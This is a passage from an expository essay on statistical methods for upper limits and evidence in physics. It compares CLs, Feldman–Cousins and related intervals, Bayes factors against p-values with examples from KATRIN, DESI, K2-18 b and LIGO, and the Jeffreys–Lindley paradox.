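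The division also keeps the method from excluding signal values that the experiment cannot test. If the expected signal is tiny, the numerator and denominator are almost equal, so CLs stays near 1 however low the count is. For larger counts, the method is still more conservative than the ordinary one. With two events and b = 2.5, it gives an upper limit of 4.6 instead of 3.8.

Zech had proposed the same ratio for a different reason. Physicists who record n events know that at most n were background, so he divided by the probability that the background would be that low. Byron Roe and Michael Woodroofe added a similar condition to Feldman and Cousins's method, considering only repetitions in which the background does not exceed the observed count. When a run records no events, only repetitions without background events remain, and the limit no longer depends on b. Punzi finds the results reasonable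 but considers the condition ad hoc because it is unclear how to apply it to other kinds of measurement.

### Limits that stop falling

Cowan, Gross, Vitells and Kyle Cranmer proposed power-constrained limits, which rule out a value of s only if the experiment had a reasonable chance of doing so. Power is the probability of rejecting a given s when there is no signal. In the table of limits for b = 2.5, only a count of zero rejects s = 1, so the power is 8%. A count of zero or one rejects s = 3, so the power is 29%, and a count of two or fewer rejects s = 4, which raises it to 54%.

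Before the run, the physicists choose a minimum power. They then exclude a signal value only if the ordinary test rejects it and the test's power for that value is at least the minimum. With a minimum of 16%, an empty run excludes signals above 2.24. Raising the minimum to 50% raises this limit to 3.80, which is the expected limit.

Lokhov and Tkachov (2014), in *Confidence intervals with a priori parameter bounds*, object that the minimum power has no reasonable interpretation, that the method's intervals contain the true value more often than they should, and that the intervals still shrink when an estimate falls below the physical range. The last objection is only partly right. With a minimum power of 16%, a low count can still push the limit below the expected one, but the limit stops falling when it reaches the smallest signal with that power.

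The usual estimate of s, n − b, is negative when the count n is below b. Since s cannot be negative, Lokhov and Tkachov's own method replaces any negative estimate with zero. All counts at or below b then have the same estimate and must have the same interval. To find the upper limit for b = 2.5, they apply Neyman's construction to the counts 0, 1 and 2 as a group. The total probability of these counts falls to 5% when s + b is 6.30, so the upper limit on s is 3.80 for all three. Lokhov and Tkachov call this the "method of sensitivity limit" because the limit depends on the background and not on how far the count fell below it.

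The next table compares the 95% upper limits that each method gives after an empty run.

| Expected background | Ordinary upper limit | Feldman and Cousins's ordering | CLs | Power-constrained, minimum 16% | Negative estimates set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.74 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 3.80 |
| 3 | none | 1.63 | 3.00 | 1.74 | 4.75 |
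| 5 | none | 1.54 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 5.51 |
| 10 | none | 1.49 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 6.96 |

In every row, power-constrained limits with a minimum power of 50% equal those in the last column. Lokhov and Tkachov's limit generally rises with the expected background, so an experiment with less background usually gets a tighter limit. But the limit falls as b increases between whole numbers, from 4.30 at b = 2 to 3.80 at b = 2.5, because the highest count in the group changes only when b reaches the next whole number. It also departs from Punzi's argument in the opposite direction from Feldman and Cousins's limit, since it weakens as the expected background rises, even though no background events appeared in an empty run. Of the methods in the table, only CLs gives the same limit in every row.

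Lokhov and Tkachov developed the method for measurements of the neutrino's mass. These experiments observe electrons from the radioactive decay of tritium, and the neutrino's mass slightly changes the electrons' energies. The change depends on the square of the mass, and random errors can make the estimate of that square negative.

An experiment in Mainz estimated the square of the mass as −1.2 or −0.6 eV², depending on one input to the analysis, with an uncertainty of about 3 eV². (An electronvolt, or eV, is a billionth of a GeV.) The experimenters considered −0.6 more reliable. Feldman and Cousins's 95% limit on the mass is 2.3 eV for −0.6 and 2.2 eV for −1.2, so the less reliable estimate gives the stricter limit. Lokhov and Tkachov's limit is 2.4 eV for both. A similar experiment in Troitsk, near Moscow, had a smaller uncertainty, and their limit for it is 2.2 eV. With their limits, readers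 can compare the two experiments directly without considering how negative each estimate was.

Physicists at KATRIN, a much more precise tritium experiment in Karlsruhe, used this construction for the result they published in April 2025. They estimated the squared mass at −0.14 eV², about one standard deviation below zero, and reported a 90% upper limit of 0.45 eV on the mass. Feldman and Cousins's method would have given about 0.3 eV, but the KATRIN physicists chose as their main result the higher limit, which does not tighten when a fluctuation pushes the estimate below zero.

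### Negative neutrino masses in cosmology

The same difficulty now matters in cosmology. The total mass of the three types of neutrino affects how the universe expanded and how galaxies clustered. Experiments in which neutrinos change from one type to another show that this total is at least about 0.06 eV. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies to trace cosmic expansion, combined its data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Assuming the standard cosmological model, it found a 95% upper limit of 0.064 eV, just above that minimum.

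This was a Bayesian limit that allowed only positive masses. When the analysts extended the model to allow negative totals, the best fit was about −0.1 eV, and the result disagreed with the minimum by about 3 sigma. They also applied the Feldman-Cousins method, with the physical boundary at zero, and obtained a 95% upper limit of 0.053 eV. The method gave a non-empty interval, but other experiments had already ruled out every value in it.

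Moving the boundary to 0.06 eV would produce an interval just above the minimum, which could look like a precise measurement of the total mass. Feldman and Cousins recommend checking separately how well the data fit the best allowed value, and treating a limit with particular caution if the probability of data that low was under 1%. The choice of method for drawing the interval does not show whether a poor fit is due to chance, an unrecognised error, or a fault in the cosmological model. The limit depends on that model, and DESI's rises to about 0.16 eV if the density of dark energy changes over time.

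### What each repair gives up

CLs and power-constrained limits avoid absurdly strict results by giving up exact coverage. With b = 2.5, CLs never gives a 95% limit below 3.0, so its coverage is 100% for any smaller signal. If the true s is just above 3.0, the limit is wrong only when the run records no events, which happens 0.4% of the time. Power-constrained limits have 100% coverage for any signal that falls short of the minimum power. Feldman and Cousins regard this extra coverage as a defect because it makes the limits less able to reject false values. In their view, anyone who wants more than 95% coverage should ask for a higher confidence level.

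The intervals of Feldman and Cousins and of Lokhov and Tkachov both keep coverage close to the stated level, as far as whole-number counts allow, but they can give odd results in individual cases. Feldman and Cousins's method gives a stricter limit to the experiment with more background. Lokhov and Tkachov's method does not distinguish between low results, even when the differences are informative. For a bell-curve measurement with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 0 is 0.61 times as probable if the true value is 1 as if it is 0, while for a reading of −2 the ratio is 0.08, yet both readings get the same interval. Lokhov and Tkachov consider this an advantage, because a limit that does not depend on how far an estimate falls below zero is less vulnerable to unknown faults in the experiment.

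Lokhov and Tkachov leave CLs out of their comparison on the grounds that it has no clear frequentist or Bayesian interpretation. In a counting experiment, however, it has an exact Bayesian counterpart. With a uniform prior on s, the credence that the signal exceeds some value s is the area under the likelihood above s, divided by the whole area. Repeated integration by parts gives

∫ from μ to ∞ of xⁿ e^(−x) dx = n! × P(n or fewer | μ)

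Setting μ to s + b gives the area above s, and setting it to b gives the whole area. Dividing the first by the second cancels the factor n! and gives the formula for CLs. A 95% CLs limit is therefore also a 95% credible limit under a uniform prior. Cowan and Lista note that the same is true for bell-curve measurements.

But Cowan and Lista do not think a uniform prior over all positive signals can represent a reasonable belief, because it gives zero probability to any finite range. Readers with other priors need not be 95% confident that the signal is below the CLs limit of 3.0 from an empty run. They can still use the ratio e^(−s) that produced this limit. D'Agostini's sensitivity bound is a limit based on that ratio, with no probability attached.

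## Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors as measures of evidence

Readers with any prior can use a ratio such as e^(−s), because the odds form of Bayes' theorem keeps what the data contribute apart from what a reader believed beforehand. For data D and hypotheses H₁ and H₀,

posterior odds = B × prior odds, where B = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)

Experimenters can publish the Bayes factor, B, and let each reader multiply it by their own prior odds, O, of H₁ against H₀. The reader's credence in H₁ then becomes BO/(1 + BO), provided that H₁ and H₀ are the only possibilities. D'Agostini (2016), in *The Waves and the Sigmas*, considers B the most useful number experimenters can provide to show how far the data alone favour a signal.

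### Comparing two exact hypotheses

When each hypothesis specifies the value of every parameter, B is simply a ratio of two likelihoods. In the counting experiment the factorials cancel, and the ratio for a signal s against background alone is

B = (1 + s/b)ⁿ e^(−s), so ln B = n ln(1 + s/b) − s

The gravitational-wave run described earlier recorded 130 coincidences, where 100 were expected from accidents alone and the signal would add 30. Each recorded coincidence multiplies B by 1.3, and the factor e^(−30) accounts for the 30 extra coincidences expected from the signal. So ln B = 130 × 0.2624 − 30 = 4.11, which gives the factor of 61 used earlier. The evidence switches from favouring accidents alone to favouring this signal at a count of 115.

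The p-value for 130 coincidences is 0.23%, whatever signal the physicists have in mind. The Bayes factor depends on the signal.

| Signal predicted | Bayes factor against accidents alone | Credence in the signal, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 92% |
| 20 | 41 | 98% |
| 30 | 61 | 98% |
| 40 | 42 | 98% |
| 60 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 80 | 0.028 | 3% |

The same 2.8 sigma excess is good evidence for a signal of 30 and strong evidence against a signal of 80. Even for the best-fitting signal, with equal prior probabilities, the credence that all the coincidences are accidental is 1.6%, seven times the p-value.

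Bayes factors from independent experiments can be combined by multiplying them, which is not true of p-values. If a second identical run records 122 coincidences, its Bayes factor for a signal of 30 is 7.5, and the combined factor for the two runs is 453. Treating them as one long run with 252 coincidences over a background of 200 gives the same number.

Because logarithms turn products into sums, Alan Turing measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A factor of 61 is about 18 decibans. D'Agostini recalls that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed 17 decibans, a factor of 50, to be reasonably confident they had found the day's Enigma key.

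### Hypotheses with free parameters

When the strength of the signal is unknown, the Bayes factor uses the likelihood averaged over a prior f for the free parameters θ:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) f(θ | H) dθ

This prior describes how strong the signal would be if it existed, while the prior odds describe how credible its existence is. Suppose f is uniform between 0 and 100 events. The average then includes signals of 80 or more, which fit the data badly, as well as signals near 30, which fit well, and the Bayes factor drops from 61 to 17. A range ten times as wide would make it ten times smaller. So when a hypothesis has free parameters, its Bayes factor depends on the reader's choice of f as well as on the data.

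The prior f must also be normalised, meaning that its total area is 1. Otherwise the integral is not an average, and P(D | H) is not a probability. A uniform prior with no upper end breaks this rule, because any constant height c gives an infinite area. With 130 coincidences, the formula would return about 1,700 × c, which is 1,700 if c is 1 and 1.7 if c is 0.001, and nothing in the problem determines c. The same prior still works for calculating an upper limit, because the posterior for s is rescaled to an area of 1 and c cancels. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee, 2025) mentions a common exception. If both hypotheses share a parameter and give it the same unnormalised prior, researchers often keep that prior, since the constant appears in both integrals and cancels in the ratio.

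### Jeffreys's scale

Harold Jeffreys attached words to ranges of the Bayes factor, and researchers still use his list.

| Bayes factor | Jeffreys's description | Credence in the less favoured hypothesis at the top of the range, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Barely worth mentioning | 24% |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 9% |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | 3% |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | 1% |
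| Over 100 | Decisive | |

The boundaries are half-powers of ten, a convenient but arbitrary spacing. The verbal labels are arbitrary too, because how much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Someone who gave a hypothesis one chance in 10,000 and then saw "decisive" evidence of 100 to 1 in its favor should still be 99% sure that it is false.

Thorngren and colleagues find the scale too generous for astronomy, where few people would call odds of 15 to 1 strong evidence. They suggest rough targets of about 370 to 1 for a detection and 1.7 million to 1 for a major discovery. These targets carry the 3 and 5 sigma conventions over to Bayes factors. If the hypotheses start at even odds, they leave the simpler one with a credence equal to the p-value of a 3 or 5 sigma result, respectively.

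The 750 GeV excess at the LHC turned out to be a false alarm. The physicist Andrew Fowlie had calculated a Bayes factor of about 10 for one model of the supposed particle, which is on the scale's border between "substantial" and "strong". D'Agostini, who cites the calculation, considered this too weak to change a sceptic's mind.

### Likelihood ratios without priors

Some statisticians want to keep the likelihood ratio but do without priors. A. W. F. Edwards, a student of Fisher's, set out this position in *Likelihood* (1972), and Richard Royall developed it in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). Its central principle, the law of likelihood, is that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that support. Royall distinguished between interpreting data as evidence, deciding what to believe, and deciding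 what to do. Beliefs and decisions require priors, but in his view interpreting evidence does not.

Royall illustrated the strength of likelihood ratios by imagining balls drawn, with replacement, from an urn that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. Each white ball drawn doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which he regarded as fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he regarded as strong. These benchmarks are also conventions, but readers can use the urn example to judge for themselves how strong a given ratio is.

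The likelihood ratio works well as a measure of evidence between exact hypotheses, but it is harder to apply to composite ones. "There is a signal of some strength" does not assign any one probability to 130 coincidences. One could use the strength that fits best, which gives a ratio of 61 over background alone. But the best-fitting strength always fits at least as well as zero, so no count could support background alone over a signal. Hypotheses with more freedom do better under this rule. In an extreme case, the hypothesis that some unknown mechanism produces exactly 130 coincidences in every run makes the observed count certain, and so beats background alone by about 1,700 to 1.

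Royall discussed a similar case, in which someone turns over the top card of a shuffled pack and finds the ace of diamonds. That card is 52 times as probable if every card in the pack is an ace of diamonds as it is if the pack is ordinary. He accepted that the card supports the trick pack over the ordinary one, and attributed our disbelief to how rare trick packs are. His answer is consistent, but it means that a large likelihood ratio may be of little use without a prior.

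Averaging over the possible strengths would penalise vague hypotheses, but it requires a prior for the strength, which likelihoodists want to avoid. They prefer to compare only exact values and report the ratio for each. A single curve can show these ratios for a search with one unknown rate. This is much harder for a model with many parameters, such as the 21-parameter model that Thorngren and colleagues fitted to a planet's atmosphere.

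### How much evidence a p-value can represent

In 2001 the statisticians Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a way to translate a p-value into the largest Bayes factor it could reasonably represent. They started from the fact that if an exactly specified null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout. If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more common. A simple family of curves with this property is

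f(p) = ξ p^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1

The smaller ξ is, the more the p-values crowd towards zero. For any observed p below 1/e, or 0.37, the curve that most favours the alternative has ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting this value gives the bound on the odds against the null hypothesis:

B ≤ 1 / (−e p ln p)

The next table applies the bound to p-values that count both tails.

| Significance | p-value | Highest odds against the null hypothesis | Lowest credence in the null hypothesis, from even prior odds |
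|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.046 | 2.6 to 1 | 28% |
| 3 sigma | 0.0027 | 23 to 1 | 4.2% |
| 4 sigma | 0.000063 | 600 to 1 | 0.17% |
| 5 sigma | 0.00000057 | 45,000 to 1 | 0.002% |

For p = 0.05 the bound is 2.5 to 1, and Sellke and his co-authors remarked that this is not particularly strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

The bound does not cover every conceivable alternative. For the 130 coincidences, with p = 0.0023, the bound is odds of 26 to 1. Averaging over signals from 0 to 100 gives 17 to 1, which is within the bound, but a signal of exactly 30 gives 61 to 1. An alternative that predicts the result precisely can exceed the bound, especially if someone chose it after seeing the data.

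### Exoplanet papers that ran the bound backwards

When a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight filters through the planet's atmosphere, and each kind of molecule absorbs particular wavelengths. To test for a molecule, astronomers fit the spectrum with and without it, then compare the two models using a Bayes factor. Björn Benneke and Sara Seager recommended this method in an influential 2013 paper. They also showed how to convert a Bayes factor into sigmas by solving the 2001 formula for p, because many colleagues were unfamiliar with Bayes factors.

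Thorngren and colleagues found this conversion in nearly every paper on exoplanet atmospheres that used Bayes factors, apart from a few that relied only on Jeffreys's scale. It makes modest odds sound impressive by turning 2.6 to 1 into "2 sigma" and 23 to 1 into "3 sigma". The conversion reverses a formula that Sellke and his co-authors derived to show how little evidence a 2 or 3 sigma result may contain.

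The best-known case is the planet K2-18 b. In 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported 3 sigma evidence for dimethyl sulfide or dimethyl disulfide, gases that on Earth come mainly from living things. Kipping and Benneke (2025), in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances*, traced the figure to Bayes factors between 17.5 and 68. The university's press release explained 3 sigma as "a 0.3% probability that they occurred by chance". This combined two mistakes, converting a Bayes factor into a p-value and then reading the p-value as the probability of a fluke. Thorngren and colleagues calculate that, at even prior odds, a Bayes factor converted to "3 sigma" leaves a 4.2% probability that the simpler model, without the two gases, is correct. If the prior probability of the gases were 1%, the same evidence would raise it to only 19%.

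The critics disagree about what went wrong. Kipping and Benneke argue that the conversion, which Benneke had helped to introduce, gives only the highest possible number of sigmas, so the team should have written "less than 3 sigma". Thorngren and colleagues reply that this gets the inequality backwards, and the algebra supports them. If a p-value of 0.0027 can represent odds of at most 23 to 1, then odds of 23 to 1 require a p-value of 0.0027 or less, which means at least 3 sigma.

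Their own objection is that the formula does not apply at all. It starts with a p-value from a particular test of an exactly specified hypothesis. A Bayes factor between two atmosphere models involves no such test, and different tests of the same data give different p-values. They show this with simulated data that follow a sloping line plus a wave. The Bayes factor in favour of a slope is 2,465, which the formula converts to a p-value of 0.000013, or 4.4 sigma. Two standard tests for a trend give p-values of 0.021 and 0.032. Those tests are weak because they do not account for the wave, but if the conversion were a valid limit, no test could give a p-value above 0.000013.

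Many detections remain strong after the conversion is corrected. For sulphur dioxide on the planet WASP-39 b, Thorngren and colleagues obtain odds of 221 to 1, which the faulty formula would convert to 3.7 sigma. At even prior odds, the model without the gas has a probability of about 0.4%, and later observations confirmed that the gas is there. The faulty formula may do more harm in planning, because astronomers often justify requests for telescope time by simulating how long they need to reach 3 sigma, and the formula leads them to request too little.

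Other conversions from odds to sigmas exist, but they disagree. Kipping and Benneke compare five, which convert odds of 23 to 1 into values ranging from 1.7 to 3.0 sigma. They recommend publishing the odds and leaving out the sigmas. Even correct odds compare only the models included in the analysis, and a molecule missing from those models might absorb at similar wavelengths. Thorngren and colleagues say the choice of models is arguably the central problem of the field.

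### Gravitational waves with few sigmas and enormous Bayes factors

D'Agostini describes the opposite case, in which a p-value made a real signal look like a fluke. The two LIGO detectors, 3,000 km apart in the United States, recorded their first gravitational waves from merging black holes between September 2015 and January 2016. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) reports both p-values and Bayes factors for three events.

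| Date in 2015 | Significance | p-value | Bayes factor, merger against noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Over 5.3 sigma | Below 0.000000075 | About 10¹²⁵ |
| 12 October | 1.7 sigma | 0.045 | About 10¹⁰ |
| 26 December | Over 5.3 sigma | Below 0.000000075 | About 10²⁶ |

The collaborations announced the first and last as detections. They gave the October event an 87% probability of being real but classed it only as a "trigger", so D'Agostini nicknamed it Cinderella. He pointed out that a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰ would turn prior odds of one to a million into posterior odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a merger.

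To show that such a combination is possible, he simulated readings from two hypotheses. Both predict a bell curve with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 under H₀ and only 0.001 under H₁. One simulated reading, −0.00079, had a p-value of 0.999 under H₀, yet it was 729 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. A p-value measures only how far a reading lies from what H₀ predicts, and the readings H₁ predicts all lie close to the H₀ mean. Black-hole mergers likewise produce a specific pattern, a wave that rises in pitch and strength and then stops, and a faint signal with that pattern may be no louder than ordinary noise.

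In LIGO's case, much of the difference between the two numbers comes from the assumptions about noise used to calculate them. The Bayes factor compared a merger with Gaussian noise, which is steady and random and follows a bell curve. Real detectors also produce glitches, short disturbances that can resemble a signal. The p-value accounted for glitches because the physicists estimated the background from time-shifted records, as their predecessors had in the 1990s. They found that noise produces an event as signal-like as the October one about 0.37 times a year, which gives a probability of about 0.045 over 46 days of data. The Bayes factor covered only a short stretch of data around the event, so a reader would have to allow for the length of the search in the prior odds.

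A glitch can have a huge Bayes factor against Gaussian noise. *Gravitational wave detection without boot straps* (2019) describes a simulated glitch with a log Bayes factor of about 1,000, far above that of any event in the table, although its significance was marginal once the analysis included the other glitches in the data. To account for glitches, Isi, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing confidence in the detection of gravitational waves from compact binaries*, used a broader noise hypothesis, in which each detector may contain either Gaussian noise or its own unrelated glitch. A real wave must produce matching signals in both detectors. Their method favoured noise for 98% of 983 background events and favoured a merger for the October event by about 6,000 to 1. These posterior odds depend on prior weights that the researchers chose to separate simulated signals from known noise.

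Ashton and Thrane (2020, *The astrophysical odds of GW151216*) instead estimated the prior odds from the known rate of mergers, at about 1 in 1,400 for each fifth of a second of data. They also allowed for glitches and for uncertainty in the strength of the Gaussian noise at each frequency. They analysed the September and October events and a disputed candidate from 16 December, which one group had considered 71% likely to be real and another 18%.

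| Date in 2015 | Bayes factor against Gaussian noise of known strength | Bayes factor with uncertain noise strength | Posterior odds, including glitches and the prior | Probability of a real signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 10¹³³ | 10⁸⁹ | 11 million to 1 | Over 99.9999% |
| 12 October | 2 × 10¹² | 540,000 | 310 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 16 December | 330,000 | 40 | 1 to 33 | 3% |

The December candidate is probably noise, although its Bayes factor was initially 330,000, over 3,000 times Jeffreys's threshold for "decisive" evidence. The Bayes factor fell mostly because the analysis then allowed for uncertainty in the strength of the noise. Ashton and Thrane tested whether this step was necessary by using time-shifted records, which should contain no real signals. Without the step, their method detected signals in those records too.

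D'Agostini was right about the October event. Nitz, Capano and colleagues (2018), in *1-OGC*, gave it a 97.6% probability of being real after improving the search, and physicists now list it as GW151012, as he had hoped. But the factor of 10¹⁰ was not the reason to believe in it, because it was evidence only against an idealised kind of noise. D'Agostini notes that the probability of a merger depends on which hypotheses one considers. The 1.7 sigma was misleading because, as Isi and colleagues point out, searches at the time did not use all the features that distinguish a wave from a glitch, so the p-value left out some of the evidence.

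### How researchers misread Bayes factors

Advocates often recommend Bayes factors because scientists misinterpret p-values. In *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022) examined 73 published papers that used a Bayes factor to test for an effect, to check whether psychologists interpret Bayes factors any better.

| Practice | Share of papers |
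|---|---|
| Did not justify, or even mention, the prior for the size of the effect | 70% |
| Did not say that the evidence was relative to another hypothesis | 60% |
| Stated flatly that there was or was not an effect | 56% |
| Used the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 18% |
| Treated the Bayes factor as a measure of the size of the effect | 12% |
| Explicitly described the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 4% |

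One paper reported a Bayes factor of 5.88 in favour of no correlation and concluded that the absence of a correlation was about six times more likely than its presence. That conclusion is correct only for a reader who began with even odds. Reading a Bayes factor as the odds between two hypotheses is the same mistake as reading a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis. A survey of 108 researchers, including specialists in statistics, found similar confusion.

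Lakens (2023), in *Preventing common misconceptions about Bayes Factors*, somewhat overstates the review's findings by summarising them as showing that 92% of the papers contained at least one misconception. Failing to justify a prior is poor reporting, but it does not show that the researchers misunderstood what a Bayes factor is. An author who calls one hypothesis six times more likely may be assuming even prior odds without saying so. These omissions still matter to readers. For the gravitational-wave events, for example, "10¹⁰ to 1 for a merger" means little unless the report also states that the alternative is Gaussian noise.

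Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research*, extended the review to 167 articles and again found signs of misconceptions. They illustrate correct use with a comparison of two groups in a study of depression, where the data were 3.7 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A reader who started at even odds should now be 79% sure that there is no difference, while one who was 80% sure of a difference should now be 52% sure of it. Even experts can easily confuse the Bayes factor with the posterior odds. Tendeiro et al. calculate the second reader's posterior odds of a difference as 1.1 to 1, but write that the data are 1.1 times more likely if there is a difference.

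## When a Bayes factor and a p-value point in opposite directions

The most serious objection to Bayes factors is that, when the size of a new effect is unknown, they depend on a prior for that size. Unlike in most measurements, the prior's influence does not fade as data accumulate, and it can be strong enough that a result with a very small p-value counts as evidence against an effect.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

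Suppose an experiment measures an effect of unknown size, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation e. The null hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero. Under the alternative, its size follows a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation t. The measured value x lies z = x/e sigma from zero.

If the null hypothesis is true, x is pure error, and its variance is e². If the alternative is true, x is the sum of an effect and an error, so it follows a wider bell curve with variance e² + t². Dividing the first probability density by the second gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis:

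B(null) = √(1 + t²/e²) × exp[−(z²/2) × t²/(t² + e²)]

When t is much larger than e, this is close to (t/e) × exp(−z²/2). The exponential factor shrinks as the result moves away from zero, but t/e grows in proportion to the width of the prior.

For a 3 sigma result with a prior 100 times as wide as the error (t/e = 100), the formula gives a Bayes factor of 100 × 0.011, or 1.1, so the data barely change the odds, although the p-value is 0.0027. For a 5 sigma result with t/e = 1,000, the Bayes factor is 0.0037, or about 270 to 1 in favour of an effect. The next table gives the odds for other cases.

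| Prior width divided by error | 2 sigma | 3 sigma | 4 sigma | 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 for an effect | 6.7 for | 39 for | 370 for |
| 10 | 1.4 against | 8.6 for | 270 for | 24,000 for |
| 100 | 14 against | 1.1 against | 30 for | 2,700 for |
| 1,000 | 140 against | 11 against | 3.0 for | 270 for |
| 10,000 | 1,400 against | 110 against | 3.4 against | 27 for |

A wide enough prior makes a result evidence for the null hypothesis, however many sigmas it has. Jeffreys described this mismatch between p-values and Bayes factors in 1939 but thought it would rarely matter in practice. Lindley showed in 1957 how extreme it could become, and called it a paradox. In the same year M. S. Bartlett pointed out that Lindley had left the prior's width out of his formula, and that including it made the answer "much more arbitrary".

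### The penalty for a wide prior

A 3 sigma result is 90 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under no effect. But the alternative hypothesis did not predict that effect's size. If t/e = 100, a strip about 2.5 errors wide around the measured value contains 1% of the prior. The data rule out nearly all of the other 99%, so averaging over the prior reduces the factor of 90 to 0.9. Physicists call this reduction the Ockham factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Jeffreys compared it to an allowance for selection, because the analyst has picked one value from a long range.

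The penalty makes sense if the prior is realistic. Suppose there are 10,000 searches with no effect and 10,000 with real effects, whose sizes follow a bell curve 100 times as wide as the error. About 96% of the real effects would appear at more than 5 sigma, and few would appear near 3 sigma. On average, about 18 searches without an effect and 16 with one would give results between 2.9 and 3.1 sigma. A frequentist can accept this calculation because it uses only frequencies, but physicists usually lack a known population of effects from which to take t.

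The Bayes factor still depends on t however much data is collected. The height of a broad prior cancels out of an estimate of the effect's size but remains in the Bayes factor, so doubling the width of a broad prior halves the odds for the effect, however precise the measurement is. The statistician Robert Kass described such results as "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically".

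Even so, more data usually settles the question. Suppose the experiment with a 3 sigma result and t/e = 100 continues until it has four times as much data, which halves its error. If the new data give the same average, the result rises to 6 sigma, and the odds become 330,000 to 1 for an effect. If the new data average zero, the result falls to 1.5 sigma, and the odds become 65 to 1 against. A prior ten times as wide would change these odds to 33,000 to 1 for and 650 to 1 against, but few people would interpret them differently. The prior matters most when a result stays at a few sigma as the data grow, and Jeffreys advised checking for correlated errors in such cases.

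### What the paradox discredits

Lindley and others blame the disagreement on judging p-values against a fixed threshold. A 3 sigma result in a precise experiment corresponds to a smaller effect than a 3 sigma result in a crude one, and is weaker evidence if effects that small were improbable to begin with. A fixed threshold also produces false alarms at the same rate however much data physicists collect. Frequentists reply that the threshold is meant to control exactly this rate, and that physicists also publish the measured size of the effect and its uncertainty, so nobody has to judge the result by its p-value alone.

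Others blame the disagreement on Bayes factors computed with vague priors. Choosing a very wide prior, even to be neutral, amounts to assuming that the effect, if it exists, is probably huge. The statistician José Bernardo finds it "deeply disturbing" that a Bayes factor can strongly favour the null hypothesis when the data fit it badly. He would use the same uninformative prior for testing as for estimation, and ask only whether the null hypothesis is compatible with the data. With enough data, his measure of incompatibility approaches (1 + z²)/2, so it ranks results much as a p-value does. Lindley answered that a prior should describe what somebody actually believes about the problem, so its width cannot be chosen arbitrarily.

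A third response is that p-values and Bayes factors measure different things, since only the Bayes factor compares the null hypothesis with a specified alternative. In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins agrees but notes that many people still find it unnerving when two "hypothesis tests" of the same data disagree so much. He also shows that the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting effect agrees with the p-value, even though it involves no imagined repetitions of the experiment, so the disagreement is not simply between frequentists and everyone else. The conflict arises because the Bayes factor averages over possible effect sizes instead of using the best-fitting one.

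The first two criticisms are sound. A significance quoted in sigmas leaves out something that affects how believable an effect is, and a Bayes factor accounts for it only as well as its prior does. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader who wants to know whether the effect is real still needs a prior for its size.

### Can an effect be exactly zero?

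The paradox also depends on giving real credence to a single value, zero, which many statisticians consider unrealistic. Ward Edwards and his colleagues wrote in 1963 that in typical applications everyone already knows the null hypothesis is false. Jay Kadane searched for about 15 years for a null hypothesis he might seriously believe, and found only one, in a test of an astrologer. If nobody believes the null hypothesis, a Bayes factor in its favour is of little interest.

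Cousins replies that physics is different, because physicists do believe that some quantities, such as the photon's mass, are exactly zero. The condensed-matter physicist Philip Anderson argued that a test for a "fifth force" should give perhaps half the prior probability to there being no such force. The null value doesn't have to be exact, because the same formula applies if the null hypothesis covers a small region around zero, so long as the region is much narrower than the measurement error. For example, the Standard Model predicts a rate of proton decay so small, containing a factor of about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, that no detector could distinguish it from zero.

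Most physicists also expect a more complete theory to replace the Standard Model one day, but Cousins argues that this does not make belief in it a convenient fiction. Newton's mechanics is still correct in a precise mathematical sense, as the low-speed limit of relativity, and physicists expect the Standard Model to survive in the same way. Their descriptions of their detectors are only approximate, but careful calibration can still allow a precise test of the theory.

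The search for kaon decays into a muon and an electron shows how large the penalty can be. Earlier experiments had excluded branching ratios above about 10⁻⁸, and the new one was designed to reach 10⁻¹². Known physics allowed at most about 10⁻¹⁷, effectively zero. Cousins thought 10⁻⁸ was roughly the right width for his prior on the branching ratio, which makes t/e about 10,000. If the errors had followed a bell curve, a 3 sigma signal would have been evidence against the decay by about 55 to 1, after accounting for the fact that branching ratios cannot be negative.

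The Bayes factor also depends on the shape of the prior. Cousins notes that many experimenters think in orders of magnitude, although he doubts that this reflects a definite belief. With a prior uniform in the logarithm of the branching ratio, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, the Bayes factor for the same signal would be about 9 to 1 in favor of the decay.

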